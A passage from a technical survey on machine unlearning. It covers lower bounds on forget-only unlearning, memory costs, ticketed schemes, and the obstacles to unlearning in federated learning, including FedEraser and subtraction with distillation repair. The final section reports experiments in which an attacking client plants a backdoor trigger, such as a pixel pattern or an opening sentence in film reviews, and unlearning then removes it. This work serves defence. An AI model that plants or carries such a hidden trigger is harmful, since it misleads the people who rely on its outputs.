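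The median has the same problem. The lists −100, −100, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 100, 100 both have a median of 0. Removing two zeros from each list changes the medians to −100 and 100.

### A lower bound on the error

To state this in general, Radić and colleagues use a definition similar to certified unlearning. For every dataset S and every forget set U of up to m examples, an algorithm must satisfy:

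d( Unlearn(Learn(S), U), Unlearn(Learn(S∖U), ∅) ) ≤ ε

Learn(S) is the trained model, S∖U is the retain set and ∅ is an empty request. The formula compares the unlearned model with a retrained model that has gone through the same algorithm with nothing to forget, so both include any noise the algorithm adds. The distance d is the larger of D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P), where D is the Rényi divergence between two probability distributions:

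D(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln Σ P(x)^α Q(x)^(1−α)

The constant α is greater than 1, and larger values give more weight to outcomes that are much more likely under P than under Q. An ε of zero means the two distributions are identical.

This condition alone is too easy to meet. An algorithm that always returned a threshold of 17 would have an ε of zero, because both sides of the comparison would be 17. Radić and colleagues therefore add a utility condition, which requires the output to stay close to the input model after an empty request. The function Γ(r) is an upper limit on the probability that the output is more than a distance r from the input model.

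Now suppose that k datasets all produce the same trained model, and that after deletion of the same forget set their retrained models are all at least Δ apart. Then for any r below Δ/2:

ε ≥ ln k + (1/γ) ln(1 − u)

ε ≥ (1/γ) ln((k − 1)/k) − ln u

Here γ is (α − 1)/α. If training is deterministic, u is Γ(r), which must lie between 0 and 1. If training is random, u also includes the probability that retraining ends up outside its expected region.

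The proof places a circle of radius r around each of the k retrained models. The circles do not overlap, because r is less than half the distance between any two models. After retraining and an empty request, the output lands in the correct circle with probability at least 1 − u. The unlearned model must have a similar distribution, so each circle must receive at least e^(−ε)(1 − u)^(1/γ) of its probability. The k circles share a total probability of at most 1, which gives the first bound. The second bound comes from the opposite requirement, that little of the probability may lie outside any one circle, because no distribution can be almost entirely inside several separate circles.

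In the blood test example, k is 2 and Δ is 40. Suppose α is 2 and an empty request has at most a 1% chance of moving the threshold by almost 20 or more. Then ε must be at least 0.67 by the first bound and at least 3.2 by the second. When ε is 3.2, an outcome with a 1% probability under one distribution can have about a 50% probability under the other, so the guarantee is very weak. With 1,000 colliding datasets, the first bound rises to 6.9. Radić and colleagues also prove a version for datasets whose trained models are nearly, but not exactly, the same.

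The bound has no upper limit for the hard-margin support vector machine (SVM), a standard learner that separates two classes with a straight boundary. Its model is the shortest vector w for which y(w · x) is at least 1 for every example x with label y, where y is +1 or −1, and the boundary is perpendicular to w.

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Example to forget | (0.1, 0), label +1 | (0.1, 0), label +1 |
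| Other positive example | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, −0.1) |
| Negative example | (−0.1, −0.1) | (−0.1, 0.1) |
| Trained model | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |
| Retrained model | (5, 5) | (5, −5) |

The two retrained vectors are 10 apart. If the coordinates are ρ instead of 0.1, the distance is 1/ρ, which grows without limit as the examples move towards the origin. At a distance of 100, an algorithm that adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 has an ε of at least 277 when α is 2. If the amount of noise is fixed, no finite ε holds for all datasets, even for deleting a single example.

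Part of this gap is only a difference in scale. The length of w does not affect which side of the boundary a point falls on. If the learner returned only the direction of w, the vectors in this construction would always be √2 apart. But the two boundaries would still be at right angles, so the algorithm could not match both.

Radić and colleagues also cover every learner that minimises the number of training errors, as long as a limited number τ of labelled examples can single out any classifier it might return. They combine up to τ examples that single out one classifier with τ + 1 copies of a set that singles out another. Because the copies outnumber the other examples, the learner returns the second classifier until the copies are deleted. This applies to many learners, but the deletion request is extreme. If τ is 4 and both sets contain four examples, the forget set is 20 of the 24 examples.

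### How much the model would have to store

Forget-only unlearning can work if the model contains enough information to distinguish datasets that would otherwise collide. Radić and colleagues measure this with the mutual information I(M; S), the number of bits that the model M reveals about a dataset S drawn at random from some chosen distribution. They show that:

I(M; S) ≥ Σ H(Wᵢ | W₁, …, Wᵢ₋₁, U₁, …, Uᵢ) − an allowance for error

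Wᵢ is the retrained model for request Uᵢ, and H is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about Wᵢ given Uᵢ and everything from the earlier requests. The sum therefore counts only new information, which matters because many different requests can expose the same next example.

For the learner that returns the lowest positive example, they divide a scale from 1 to N into n equal intervals and place one example at random in each. The examples in the first m − 1 intervals are negative and the rest are positive, where m is the largest number of examples a request can cover. With 20 examples on a scale from 1 to 20,480 and requests that cover up to 10 examples, each interval has 1,024 positions and the first positive example is in the tenth interval. The trained threshold is that example's position, so it reveals log₂(1,024) = 10 bits of information.

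Deleting that example moves the threshold to the example in the 11th interval. Deleting two positive examples moves it to the one in the 12th, and so on up to the 20th. These ten positions are independent, so a model that can handle all the deletion requests must store about 100 bits. In general, ordinary training stores log(N/n) bits, while handling deletions of up to m examples requires about m · log(N/n).

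The exact bound includes the allowance for error:

I(M; S) ≥ m [ log(N/n) − β log(N/n − 1) − h(β) ]

β is e^(γε)η^γ, up to a maximum of 1 − n/N, and limits the probability that the unlearned threshold is wrong. η is the probability that an empty request changes the model, and h(β) is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability β. If α is 2, ε is 1 and η is 0.01%, the requirement falls from 100 bits to 97. If η is 1%, it falls to 77.

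A single threshold on this scale can hold at most about 14 bits, so the developer would have to store something besides the threshold. A hundred bits is very little, but the amount grows with the number of deletions. With a million examples, the same 1,024 positions per interval and up to half a million deletions, the amount would be 5 million bits, half of all the information in the examples' positions.

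Ordinary training can also produce a model with no information about the dataset. Suppose each example is a vote of +1 or −1 from one of many towns. Ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights, fits one weight per town. Each weight is the sum of the town's votes divided by n + λ, where n is the number of votes in that town and λ is a constant. If every town is evenly split, all the weights are zero, however many people voted. The table shows what happens when λ is 1 and one person who voted +1 asks to be forgotten.

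| Votes in the town | Weight before | Weight after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for, 1 against | 0 | −1/2 |
| 2 for, 2 against | 0 | −1/4 |
| 3 for, 3 against | 0 | −1/6 |

An algorithm that receives only the zeros and the deleted vote cannot determine which row applies. Radić and colleagues show that the model would need at least (n/8) log₂ 3 bits for n votes before allowing for error, which is about 1,585 bits for 8,000 votes.

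Using the forget set to estimate the curvature for a Newton step would not help, because a single vote has the same curvature whether the town had two voters or six. Storing the number of voters in each town would solve the problem.

### A different learner may need less

The bounds above apply to particular learners, and another learner for the same task can need far less information. *Ticketed Learning-Unlearning Schemes* (Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues, 2023) describes a learner that finds a threshold by binary search. It starts at the middle of the range, moves to the lower or upper half if that threshold misclassifies anything, and repeats until a threshold makes no errors. It also stores the number of errors at each threshold it tried.

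On a range from 0 to 100, both blood test datasets lead to a threshold of 25. The learner tries 50 first, where dataset A has two errors (30 and 40) and dataset B has one (30). To forget the 30, the developer subtracts its error from the stored count. A still has one error, so its threshold stays at 25, but B has none left, so its threshold becomes 50. Retraining the same learner without the 30 would give the same two thresholds.

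This method needs on the order of log N · log n bits, however many examples people want deleted. For the million examples above, that is roughly 600 bits instead of 5 million. It works only if some threshold classifies all the original examples correctly.

Without that assumption, even thresholds need a lot of memory. *The Space Complexity of Learning-Unlearning Algorithms* (Cherapanamjeri, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studies whether any classifier of a given type fits all the examples that remain after a deletion. If the negative examples are 10 and 50 and the positive ones are 30 and 90, no threshold fits until the 50 is deleted. When data are only added, the developer can track which thresholds fit by storing just the largest negative and the smallest positive example. But to answer correctly after any possible deletion, the developer must store a number of bits proportional to the size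 of the dataset.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues' general lower bound depends on the eluder dimension, a measure of how complex a family of classifiers is. The developer must store at least on the order of n bits or the eluder dimension, whichever is smaller. This bound is the same for every algorithm for the task, so the eluder dimension cannot explain why one threshold learner needs more memory than another. It also counts everything the developer stores centrally. Radić and colleagues' bounds depend on the learner and count only what is in the model. They also cover regression and other tasks that Cherapanamjeri and colleagues do not directly address.

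Limiting the number of deletions in advance can greatly reduce the memory needed. To prepare for one deletion, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues store every example whose removal would allow some classifier to fit the rest. For linear classifiers with d features, there are at most d + 2 such examples, or 12 for ten features, however large the dataset is. For k deletions, the memory needed grows roughly as d to the power of k.

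Learners can also avoid the problem by limiting how far any deletion could move the model. Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, consider convex losses and algorithms that keep nothing but the model. They show that differentially private training makes it possible to forget up to about this many examples:

nεa / √(d ln(1/δ))

Here a is the acceptable increase in the expected loss, d is the number of weights, and ε and δ are the limits from certified unlearning. With a million examples, 10,000 weights, ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and a = 0.01, this is about 30 examples, ignoring a constant factor. No algorithm that stores only the model can do better in general. The impossibility result does not apply to differentially private training because the noise added during training hides the difference between the retrained models, so step 2 of the argument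 fails.

### What the result means for ordinary requests and large networks

The impossibility result concerns the worst case over all datasets and requests, and many requests are much easier. In the blood test example, deleting the 90 leaves the threshold at 30 in both datasets. A forget-only algorithm can even determine this, because 90 is not the threshold. Radić and colleagues also cite *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024), which found that simple methods with formal guarantees work well for deleting typical examples, but that deleting unusual ones can be harder than retraining.

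A developer with the retain set can add less noise when the data are well behaved. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal, 2026) shows that certified unlearning needs only enough noise to hide the largest change that any forget set of the permitted size could have caused, given the actual retain set. For example, if 1,001 retained values are evenly spaced from 0 to 100, two extra values can move the median by at most 0.1. In the worst possible dataset on the same scale, they could move it by 100, so the developer can use a thousandth of the noise needed for that case. A forget-only algorithm cannot make this reduction because it needs the retain set to check that the data are well behaved.

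For neural networks, there is evidence for parts of the argument. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that different data can lead to almost the same network. Each training update averages the effects of a whole batch, so a batch without a particular example can produce nearly the same update as one that contains it. This supports step 1 but does not show that deleting the same examples would then require very different networks.

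Unlearning methods that use only gradients computed on the forget set can have different effects depending on the order in which the model learned its training data. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 1 to 14 billion weights on the same four datasets in four different orders, then made them all forget the same dataset. In one 8-billion-weight model, gradient ascent, which increases the model's error on the forget set, reduced the average log probability of the unwanted responses by 14.9 when the model had learned them first, but by only 2.9 when it had learned them last. The effect of unlearning on accuracy at school mathematics problems also varied by more than 20 percentage points between orders.

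For a simple linear model, Yu and colleagues prove that gradient ascent makes the difference between two such models grow exponentially, so they cannot both stay close to the same retrained model. However, their argument assumes a single target, and retraining in each original order might produce two different models. It also leaves open whether an algorithm could treat the two models differently by using the differences between their starting weights, which colliding models do not have.

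It is unknown whether the memory bounds are a practical obstacle for large networks. ResNet-18's weights can hold about 360 million bits, far more than the threshold learner needed for a million examples, and large networks are known to memorise some of their training data. Radić and colleagues leave open whether an unlearning algorithm could extract the information it needs from what a network has memorised. Their bounds also do not show which facts about the data a network should store.

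### Where the missing information can come from

A developer can get around the impossibility result by giving the algorithm something that differs between the colliding datasets. The log used in amnesiac unlearning can differ, because two training runs that end at the same weights may have made different updates. But subtracting the logged updates is generally not a correct way to use the log. Summaries such as the vote counts or the errors from the binary search take much less space than the log, but the developer has to choose them before training and for a particular learner.

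The impossibility result still applies if a method generates artificial images from the trained model or alters the forget set to stand in for other classes. Such a method has only the model and possibly the forget set as inputs, so it would produce the same proxies for two colliding datasets. These proxies can help preserve what the model has learned, but they cannot recover what training discarded. A surrogate dataset from elsewhere, like the one Basaran and colleagues use, adds information about what similar data usually look like, but not about the particular examples in the retain set.

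The people in the dataset can also hold the missing information. In the ticketed scheme of Ghazi and colleagues, the developer gives each person a small encrypted file, called a ticket, which they return with their deletion request. The developer arranges the examples in a tree, and each ticket summarises the groups that its owner does not belong to. With eight people and a learner that returns the lowest positive example, a ticket would list the lowest positive example in each of three groups: the owner's neighbour, the next pair and the other four people. If the owner asks to be forgotten, the lowest of these three numbers becomes the new threshold. With a million people, each ticket would need only about 20 numbers.

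## Why these methods do not carry over to federated learning

Papers on federated unlearning often begin by ruling out the methods made for ordinary training. Romandini and colleagues give unlearning with an incompetent teacher as their example of a method that cannot be transferred directly. Halimi, Kadhe and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Unlearning: How to Efficiently Erase a Client in FL?*, include the work of Graves and colleagues in a similar list. The argument consists of four claims:

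1. Teacher-student unlearning trains on the forget set and part of the retain set together, but no party in a federation (the server and its clients) has both in full.
2. Amnesiac unlearning subtracts stored updates, but the server normally keeps no client updates.
3. A client update combines all of the client's examples, so even a full client history does not allow the server to subtract one of them.
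4. A client that takes part in every round influences every global update, but subtraction works only if it removes a small part of the training.

Some of these claims are true of hospitals but not phones, or the reverse, and several depend on the server's design.

### No party has both sets of data

Who has the data depends on what the model should forget.

| Request | Who has the forget set | Who has the retain set |
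|---|---|---|
| Client unlearning | The departing client | All the other clients |
| Sample unlearning | The client that makes the request | That client has a part, the others have the rest |
| Class unlearning | Every client with examples of the class | All clients, each with a part |

Client unlearning is the hardest case. Nguyen, Hansaja and colleagues (2026), in *Computation and Communication Efficient Federated Unlearning via On-server Gradient Conflict Mitigation*, point out that unlearning usually means increasing the loss on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set, and that a departing client has no retain data. The method of Chundawat and colleagues also needs a retain set, and it made models far less accurate when Chen and colleagues ran it without one.

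Sample unlearning is easier. A hospital that has to forget one patient still has its other patients' records, so it can run the whole method itself. Nguyen and colleagues and *ToFU* (Tran, Nguyen-Le and Pham, 2025) note that these clients have both the data to forget and data to retain. However, a hospital's own records may be a poor sample of the full retain set. A children's hospital could protect what the model learned about children but might damage what it learned about adults from other hospitals' records.

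In principle, the forget set and the retain set can be in different places. The loss in teacher-student unlearning is a sum with one term per example, and each term depends only on that example and the three networks. Every client can get the competent teacher, which is the current global model, and can create the same incompetent teacher from a shared random seed. The departing client could compute the gradient for its forget-set examples while the others compute theirs for the retain set. If each client sends one gradient per round and the server weights them by the number of examples, their average is the gradient that a developer with all the data would compute.

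This makes the method slow, because every training step becomes a round of communication. To forget one CIFAR-100 class, Chundawat and colleagues used 15,350 images. In batches of 128, that would take 120 rounds, and the departing client would have to stay for every round that uses its data.

Clients could take many steps between rounds instead, as they do in federated averaging, but averaging would then dilute the forgetting. If one of ten clients with equally large datasets trains its copy to forget and the other nine change nothing, the average keeps only a tenth of the change. The other clients' normal training may then undo part of that. Jeong and colleagues conclude that unlearning on one client has little effect if the server averages the result with the other clients' models. Halimi and colleagues avoid this by making the departing client's unlearned model the new global model, which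 the remaining clients then repair.

Other methods reduce the need for data. *FedQUIT* (2024) builds a teacher from the global model and trains only on the departing client's data, and *Class-wise Federated Unlearning* (2023) uses the averaged outputs of several untrained teachers as labels for the data to forget. Generated images could replace the retain set.

A surrogate dataset is harder to use because the method of Basaran and colleagues requires the size of the original dataset. According to *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization*, a server working with phones cannot compute the total number of examples because only some phones are available at any time.

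### The server keeps no client updates

Amnesiac unlearning needs a log of individual updates, which Google's system for training on phones does not keep. Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues (2019) explain in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* that the server holds incoming updates in memory and writes nothing to permanent storage until it has combined them. This is faster and leaves no log of individual updates for an attacker to steal. With secure aggregation, the updates stay encrypted even in memory. Random relabelling, by contrast, needs only the forget set, so a client can run it on its own data.

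A log might not help that server anyway, because phones send their updates anonymously. The system checks only that the device and the app are genuine.

Engineers can build a server that does keep updates. FedEraser, which Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Federated Unlearning*, adds this function to an ordinary server, saving updates at regular intervals. *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (2021) describes a working system that stores each device's results so that different teams can combine them in their own ways. Storing the results increases the risk of attack, which the system's designers accepted because the devices send only small amounts of information. They acknowledge that the risk matters more when devices send model updates.

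*FedQUIT* lists three problems with keeping client histories. The server has to link updates to the client that asks to be forgotten, which weakens the privacy that federated learning is supposed to provide. Keeping histories also breaks the principle that updates should be short-lived, and it may need an impractical amount of storage.

The storage needed varies enormously. Ten hospitals that train ResNet-18 for 100 rounds send 1,000 updates of 45 MB each, or 45 GB in total, which fits on a memory stick. The Gboard model that Daly and colleagues describe received about 19.5 million updates. Bonawitz and colleagues report that updates in Google's system range from kilobytes to tens of megabytes. At 10 MB each, the Gboard updates would take up 195 TB.

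Even with secure aggregation, the server could do a cruder kind of subtraction. It still obtains the sum of the updates in each round and could save it, which takes no more space than one client update. To remove a phone's influence, it could then subtract every round in which the phone took part, treating each round as Graves and colleagues treat a batch.

For Gboard, this would mean subtracting about 2.3 of the 3,000 rounds per phone, or 0.08%. Graves and colleagues found that accuracy held with up to about 1% subtracted, although they tested a different kind of network. Thirteen requests would reach that level. If one in 10,000 of the 8.5 million contributing phones asked to be forgotten, the 850 requests would affect about 48% of the rounds. Subtracting a round would also remove the contributions of about 6,500 other phones. Because the phones are anonymous to the server, each phone would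 have to keep its own list of the rounds it joined.

### One update contains many examples

Suppose the server has saved every client update and a hospital asks it to forget one patient. In amnesiac unlearning, each stored update comes from a single batch, but a client update covers all the training the hospital did in a round. If the hospital trains on 10,000 records in batches of 64 and makes five passes through the data, its client update is the sum of 785 batch updates. Subtracting that update would remove what the model learned from all 10,000 records in that round.

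A client's update is the sum of the changes made in its training steps, and the server cannot split that sum into the individual changes. In the earlier one-weight example of amnesiac unlearning, the values 4, 10 and 2 moved the weight from 0 to 4, with each step going halfway to the next value. A hospital with those three patients would send an update of +4, but so would a hospital with a single patient whose value is 8. The server therefore cannot work out from the update how many patients there were or how much the 10 contributed. *QuickDrop* (2023) notes that some existing methods need the updates from each client's individual batches, which the server may be unable to collect.

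The hospital can supply the missing detail itself if it has kept the global weights it received at the start of the round. It repeats its local training from those weights without the patient whose value is 10, and gets an update of +2 instead of +4. It sends the difference of 2 to the server, which multiplies it by the hospital's share of the average and subtracts the result. This is more accurate than a log of batch updates, which would have recorded +4 for that patient alone.

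But it corrects only one round. In all later rounds, every hospital started from weights that the patient had influenced. The patient's hospital would have to repeat its training for each of those rounds to correct its own updates, and the other hospitals' updates would still be wrong.

These problems do not arise when all of a client's data must be removed. If a hospital leaves, its updates were computed from exactly the data to remove, and the same is usually true of a phone.

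### A client that takes part in every round

In projects among hospitals or banks, all clients typically take part in every round, according to Halimi and colleagues. Every global update therefore includes each client's influence. If one client leaves, subtracting whole rounds would return the model to its untrained starting weights. To subtract only that client's share, the server needs a history of that client's updates.

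To see how well this works, suppose clients A and B train a model with a single weight θ and the loss ½(θ − x)². A's only example is x = 4 and B's is x = 10. Each client takes one gradient step per round with step size 0.5, the server weights their updates equally, and θ starts at 0.

| Round | Weight at start | A's update | B's update | Average | Weight at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +2 | +5 | +3.5 | 3.5 |
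| 2 | 3.5 | +0.25 | +3.25 | +1.75 | 5.25 |

Half of each of B's updates went into the model, for a total of 2.5 + 1.625 = 4.125. Subtracting this from the weight of 5.25 leaves 1.125. Training on A alone would have moved the weight from 0 to 2 and then to 3, so the weight was 2.25 too high before the subtraction and is 1.875 too low after it.

The error has two causes. First, the server counted A's updates at half strength because B also took part, whereas it would have counted them fully if A had trained alone. Doubling A's share corrects this and gives 2.25. The remaining error of 0.75 comes from the second round, which A started from 3.5 instead of 2. B had already moved the weight most of the way to 4, so A sent an update of only +0.25 instead of +1.

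Further training makes the result much worse:

| Rounds | Trained weight | After subtracting B's share | Trained on A alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 5.25 | 1.13 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 6.78 | −0.36 | 3.88 |
| 10 | 6.99 | −4.00 | 4.00 |
| 20 | 7.00 | −11.50 | 4.00 |

The trained weight settles at 7, halfway between the two examples. From then on, A sends −1.5 and B sends +1.5 in every round. These updates cancel out, so the model stops changing, but B's stored total keeps growing, and the server subtracts another 0.75 for each extra round. Doubling A's share no longer helps, since after ten rounds it would give a weight of −8.

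This growth occurs because the clients have different data. If B's example were also 4, both clients' updates would shrink towards zero, and subtracting B's share and doubling the rest would give exactly the retrained weight. Clients in real federations nearly always have different data, but developers often lower the step size during training, which would slow the growth. The size of the error in a neural network cannot be inferred from a model with one weight.

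The amount to subtract is also large. If ten equally large hospitals take part in every round, removing one means subtracting about a tenth of the training, far more than the 1% of batches that Graves and colleagues could remove safely. The comparison is rough, because the server subtracts a small part of every update, while Graves and colleagues subtracted a few updates in full.

*A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* notes that when federated learning runs on phones, a particular phone often takes part only once. Each round includes hundreds or thousands of phones, so subtracting one phone's contribution would hardly change the model.

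A server can also subtract a client's updates first and repair the model afterwards. *On Knowledge Editing in Federated Learning* (2023) describes a method by Wu and colleagues that removes a client's accumulated updates and then restores the model's performance by distillation, without using any client's data. Additional training rounds with the remaining clients can also repair the model.

In the two-client example, each round with A alone halves the distance to 4. After ten rounds of joint training, the model is 3 away from 4 if the server subtracts nothing and 8 away if it subtracts B's share. The untrained model, at 0, is 4 away. The server would therefore do better to retrain from scratch than to subtract, and better still to continue training without B. In a neural network, traces of the departing client's data may remain for a long time if training continues without it, so subtraction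 could still be useful there.

### Clients that have left, and clients with unusual data

Many proposed solutions depend on the departing client's help. In the standard procedure that *DRAUN* (2025) describes, a client asks to be forgotten, and the server keeps it active for the following rounds. In each one, the client trains for one epoch on the data to be removed and sends back the result. This is reasonable for a hospital that has to remove one patient's record, but less realistic for someone who wants to be forgotten because they are deleting the app.

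The client may also have lost the forget set. Bonawitz and colleagues recommend that apps automatically delete old training data after a set time, where appropriate. A phone could therefore be available when the request arrives but no longer have the examples it trained on months earlier. If the server has kept no updates either, only the model still reflects those examples, and neither the phone nor the server has anything to guide the unlearning. Jeong and colleagues warn that some of a client's influence may remain in the model if the client leaves before unlearning is complete.

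The remaining clients can also be hard to reach. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* notes that a server typically cannot contact a particular phone, because the phones have no identifiers, and that at least 5% of the phones in a round are expected to drop out. Romandini and colleagues add that a client from an earlier round may have lost its connection, run low on battery or decided to stop taking part. The server therefore cannot repeat the original training with only the departing client left out, even if it saved the global model after every round.

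Returning to a model saved before the client joined is possible, but *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* (2025) points out that this invalidates all later rounds. If the client took part from the first round, the only such model is the untrained one.

Differences between the clients' data make subtraction less accurate, but they can also help a model forget without any special method. Romandini and colleagues simulated 500 clients, of which 4% took part in each round, and had one client leave after 50 of 100 rounds. When all clients had similar data, the model remained more accurate on the departed client's data than a model never trained on that data, and this advantage lasted until the end of the experiment. When the clients had very different data, the advantage disappeared after a few rounds.

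However, unusual clients do not necessarily leave less of a trace while they take part. In another experiment by Romandini and colleagues, on CIFAR-100, including a client raised the model's accuracy on that client's training data from 77% to 87% when all clients had similar data, and from 67% to 95% when their data differed. The server cannot easily tell which case applies because it cannot see the data.

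### How much of the argument is true of every federation

| Claim | Hospitals and banks | Phones |
|---|---|---|
| No party has both the forget set and the full retain set | True | True |
| The server has no client history | A choice that is cheap to change | A choice that is expensive to change, and harder with secure aggregation and anonymous clients |
| The stored updates cover too many examples | True when one patient or customer asks | Rarely matters, since a client is usually one person |
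| The client influenced too many of the updates | Usually true | Usually false |

Only the separation of the data applies to all federated systems, and *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* makes it part of the definition of federated learning. The definition also describes updates as "intended for immediate aggregation", so a server that stores them goes against the purpose of federated learning, even though the raw data stay with the clients. Designers decide for each system whether to use secure aggregation, whether clients are anonymous, how many local steps to run per round and how often each client takes part.

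Amnesiac unlearning faces different obstacles with hospitals than with phones. A federation of hospitals could easily store each client's updates, but a departing hospital has usually influenced every round, so subtracting its updates can leave the model far from the retrained one. A phone's contribution is small enough to subtract with little damage, but the server has normally discarded it or never received it separately. A server that stored each phone's updates could in principle use the method, but this would take a lot of storage and considerably weaken privacy.

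Teacher-student unlearning depends more on whether the departing client is still available. If that client has left or deleted its data, the method cannot run in its original form, because no one can give the student the examples it should forget. If the client stays, it and the other clients can each do their part of the training on their own devices. Both methods therefore fail when a standard server tries to run them unchanged and on its own, but this does not rule out modified versions that a federation could use.

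## Federated methods that store client updates

A server that stores client updates can subtract the departing client's updates from the model, with or without repairing the damage afterwards. It can also use the other clients' stored updates to speed up retraining.

### FedEraser: correcting the old updates

When a client leaves, the server still has the other clients' updates, but it cannot simply add them up again. Each client computed its updates from a global model that the departing client had influenced. In FedEraser, the method of Liu and colleagues, the remaining clients do some extra training to correct those updates.

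During normal training, the server saves all client updates from one round in every Δt. After a request, it proceeds as follows:

1. The server discards the departing client's updates and returns to the initial model. It adds the average of the other clients' first-round updates, which need no correction because no client had yet influenced the model.
2. The remaining clients train the resulting model on their own data, with fewer passes than in the original training.
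3. For each client, the server combines the length of the stored update with the direction of the new one.
4. The server averages the corrected updates and adds the result to the model.
5. The server and clients repeat steps 2 to 4 for every saved round.

The correction in step 3 is:

Ũ = ‖U‖ · Û / ‖Û‖

The corrected update Ũ has the length of the stored update U and the direction of the new update Û. For example, if U has a length of 10 and Û is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, then Ũ is (6, 8). The method assumes that a short training run finds the right direction and that the old length is still about right.

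In the two-client example from the previous section, client A's only data point is 4, client B's is 10, and B leaves. The table gives the weight after unlearning if the server saved every round.

| Rounds | Trained on A alone | A's stored updates, uncorrected | FedEraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 3.88 | −0.72 | 5.22 |
| 10 | 4.00 | −8.01 | 3.79 |
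| 20 | 4.00 | −23.00 | 3.79 |

Without correction, the weight keeps drifting away from 4. FedEraser stays close, but in later rounds it jumps between about 3.79 and 5.29. This happens because A kept sending updates with a length of about 1.5 while B was pulling the weight the other way, and FedEraser still takes steps of that length when the weight is already near 4. A single weight can only go up or down, so we can infer little from this example about how large the error would be in a network.

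FedEraser is faster than retraining by a factor of Δt/r, where Δt is the interval between saved rounds and r is the number of local passes in step 2 divided by the original number. Liu and colleagues saved every second round (Δt = 2) and halved the local training (r = 1/2), so they expected a fourfold speed-up. They tested this with 20 clients.

| Dataset | Retraining | FedEraser | Speed-up | FedEraser's test accuracy | Difference from retrained model |
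|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census records (Adult) | 169 s | 50 s | 3.4 | 85.3% | 0.8 points |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,080 s | 223 s | 4.8 | 98.6% | 0.5 points |
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 375 s | 92 s | 4.1 | 94.3% | 0.6 points |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 3,010 s | 751 s | 4.0 | 56.2% | 0.5 points |

Adding up the stored updates without correcting them took less than a second, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 40.8%. On the census data, the last layer's weights differed in direction from the retrained model's by an average of 4.0 degrees with FedEraser's correction, compared with 10.6 degrees without it. A membership inference attack was about equally successful against FedEraser's models and the retrained ones.

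The networks were small, and Liu and colleagues ran the whole federation on one workstation, so the times include no real network delays. Shorter local training does not reduce the number of messages, so if communication takes most of the time, the speed-up would be closer to 2 than 4.

Saving client updates from fewer rounds makes FedEraser faster, but may leave more of the departing client's influence in the model. Liu and colleagues suspected this because accuracy on the departed client's shopping records rose from 81.3% to 93.7% as they went from saving every round to saving every tenth. However, accuracy on test data rose almost as much, from 80.1% to 92.1%, so the model may simply have become better at the task.

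FedEraser needs nothing from the departing client, but the remaining clients must still be available and still have their data. Wu, Zhu and Mitra (2022), in *Federated Unlearning with Knowledge Distillation*, object that devices have little storage and may delete their data at any time after training.

*FedRecover* (2022) reduces the remaining clients' work by having the server estimate the updates they would send. In the example, A's stored update for round 2 was +0.25, starting from a weight of 3.5. Without B, A would have started from 2. A's update grows by 0.5 for each unit the weight drops, so the server estimates 0.25 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1, exactly what A would have sent.

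In a network, the rate of change is a Hessian, which the server can only approximate. According to Romandini and colleagues, the clients compute exact updates in the first rounds and periodically afterwards, and the server uses these to improve its approximation. The server also requests an exact update from a client whenever an estimate looks suspiciously large. Increasing the number of exact updates brings the result closer to that of retraining.

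### Subtracting the updates and repairing the damage

Wu and colleagues combine the central ideas of amnesiac and teacher-student unlearning. The server subtracts the departing client's stored updates, then repairs the model by distillation from the old global model, without requiring any work from the clients.

With N equally weighted clients, the subtraction is:

M′ = M − (1/N) Σ Δₜ, summed over all rounds t

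M is the final global model and Δₜ is the departing client's update in round t. Wu and colleagues considered rescaling the other clients' updates as if only N − 1 clients had taken part, but this would magnify every past change to the model, along with the errors. Instead, they treat the departing client as if it had taken part in every round but sent an update of zero.

The repair is necessary because the other clients computed their later updates from a model that included the subtracted updates. In the 2022 experiments with ten clients, subtracting one client's updates reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 80.8% to 10.0%, which is no better than guessing.

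The server repairs the damaged model, the student, by training it to match the old global model, the teacher, on unlabelled examples. It divides both models' raw scores by a constant called the temperature, which makes the probabilities more even and so gives less likely answers more weight. In the experiments, the server had as many examples as one client, drawn from the same dataset but not used by any client. Such similar data might be hard to obtain in practice, especially if the clients' data are medical scans or private messages.

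Wu and colleagues tested forgetting with a backdoor, a hidden rule that an attacker plants by training on manipulated examples. The attacker was a client that taught the model to misclassify images containing a small pattern of pixels, or film reviews beginning with a particular sentence. Only the attacker's data contains this rule, so the model should lose it when the attacker's contribution is removed. The table gives results from a later paper by Wu, Zhu and colleagues, *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, which used ten clients, including one attacker. Each cell shows test accuracy, then how often the backdoor worked.

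| Stage | Digits (MNIST) | Photographs (CIFAR-10, VGG16) | Traffic signs (GTSRB) | Film reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 98.9% / 98.9% | 84.1% / 96.2% | 99.7% / 96.0% | 92.4% / 100% |
| After subtraction | 93.6% / 0.1% | 32.9% / 0% | 11.2% / 0% | 91.6% / 5.6% |
| After distillation | 98.7% / 0.3% | 84.8% / 2.2% | 99.2% / 0% | 92.9% / 7.5% |
| Retrained model | 98.7% / 0.3% | 84.3% / 3.8% | 99.6% / 0% | 92.4% / 8.9% |
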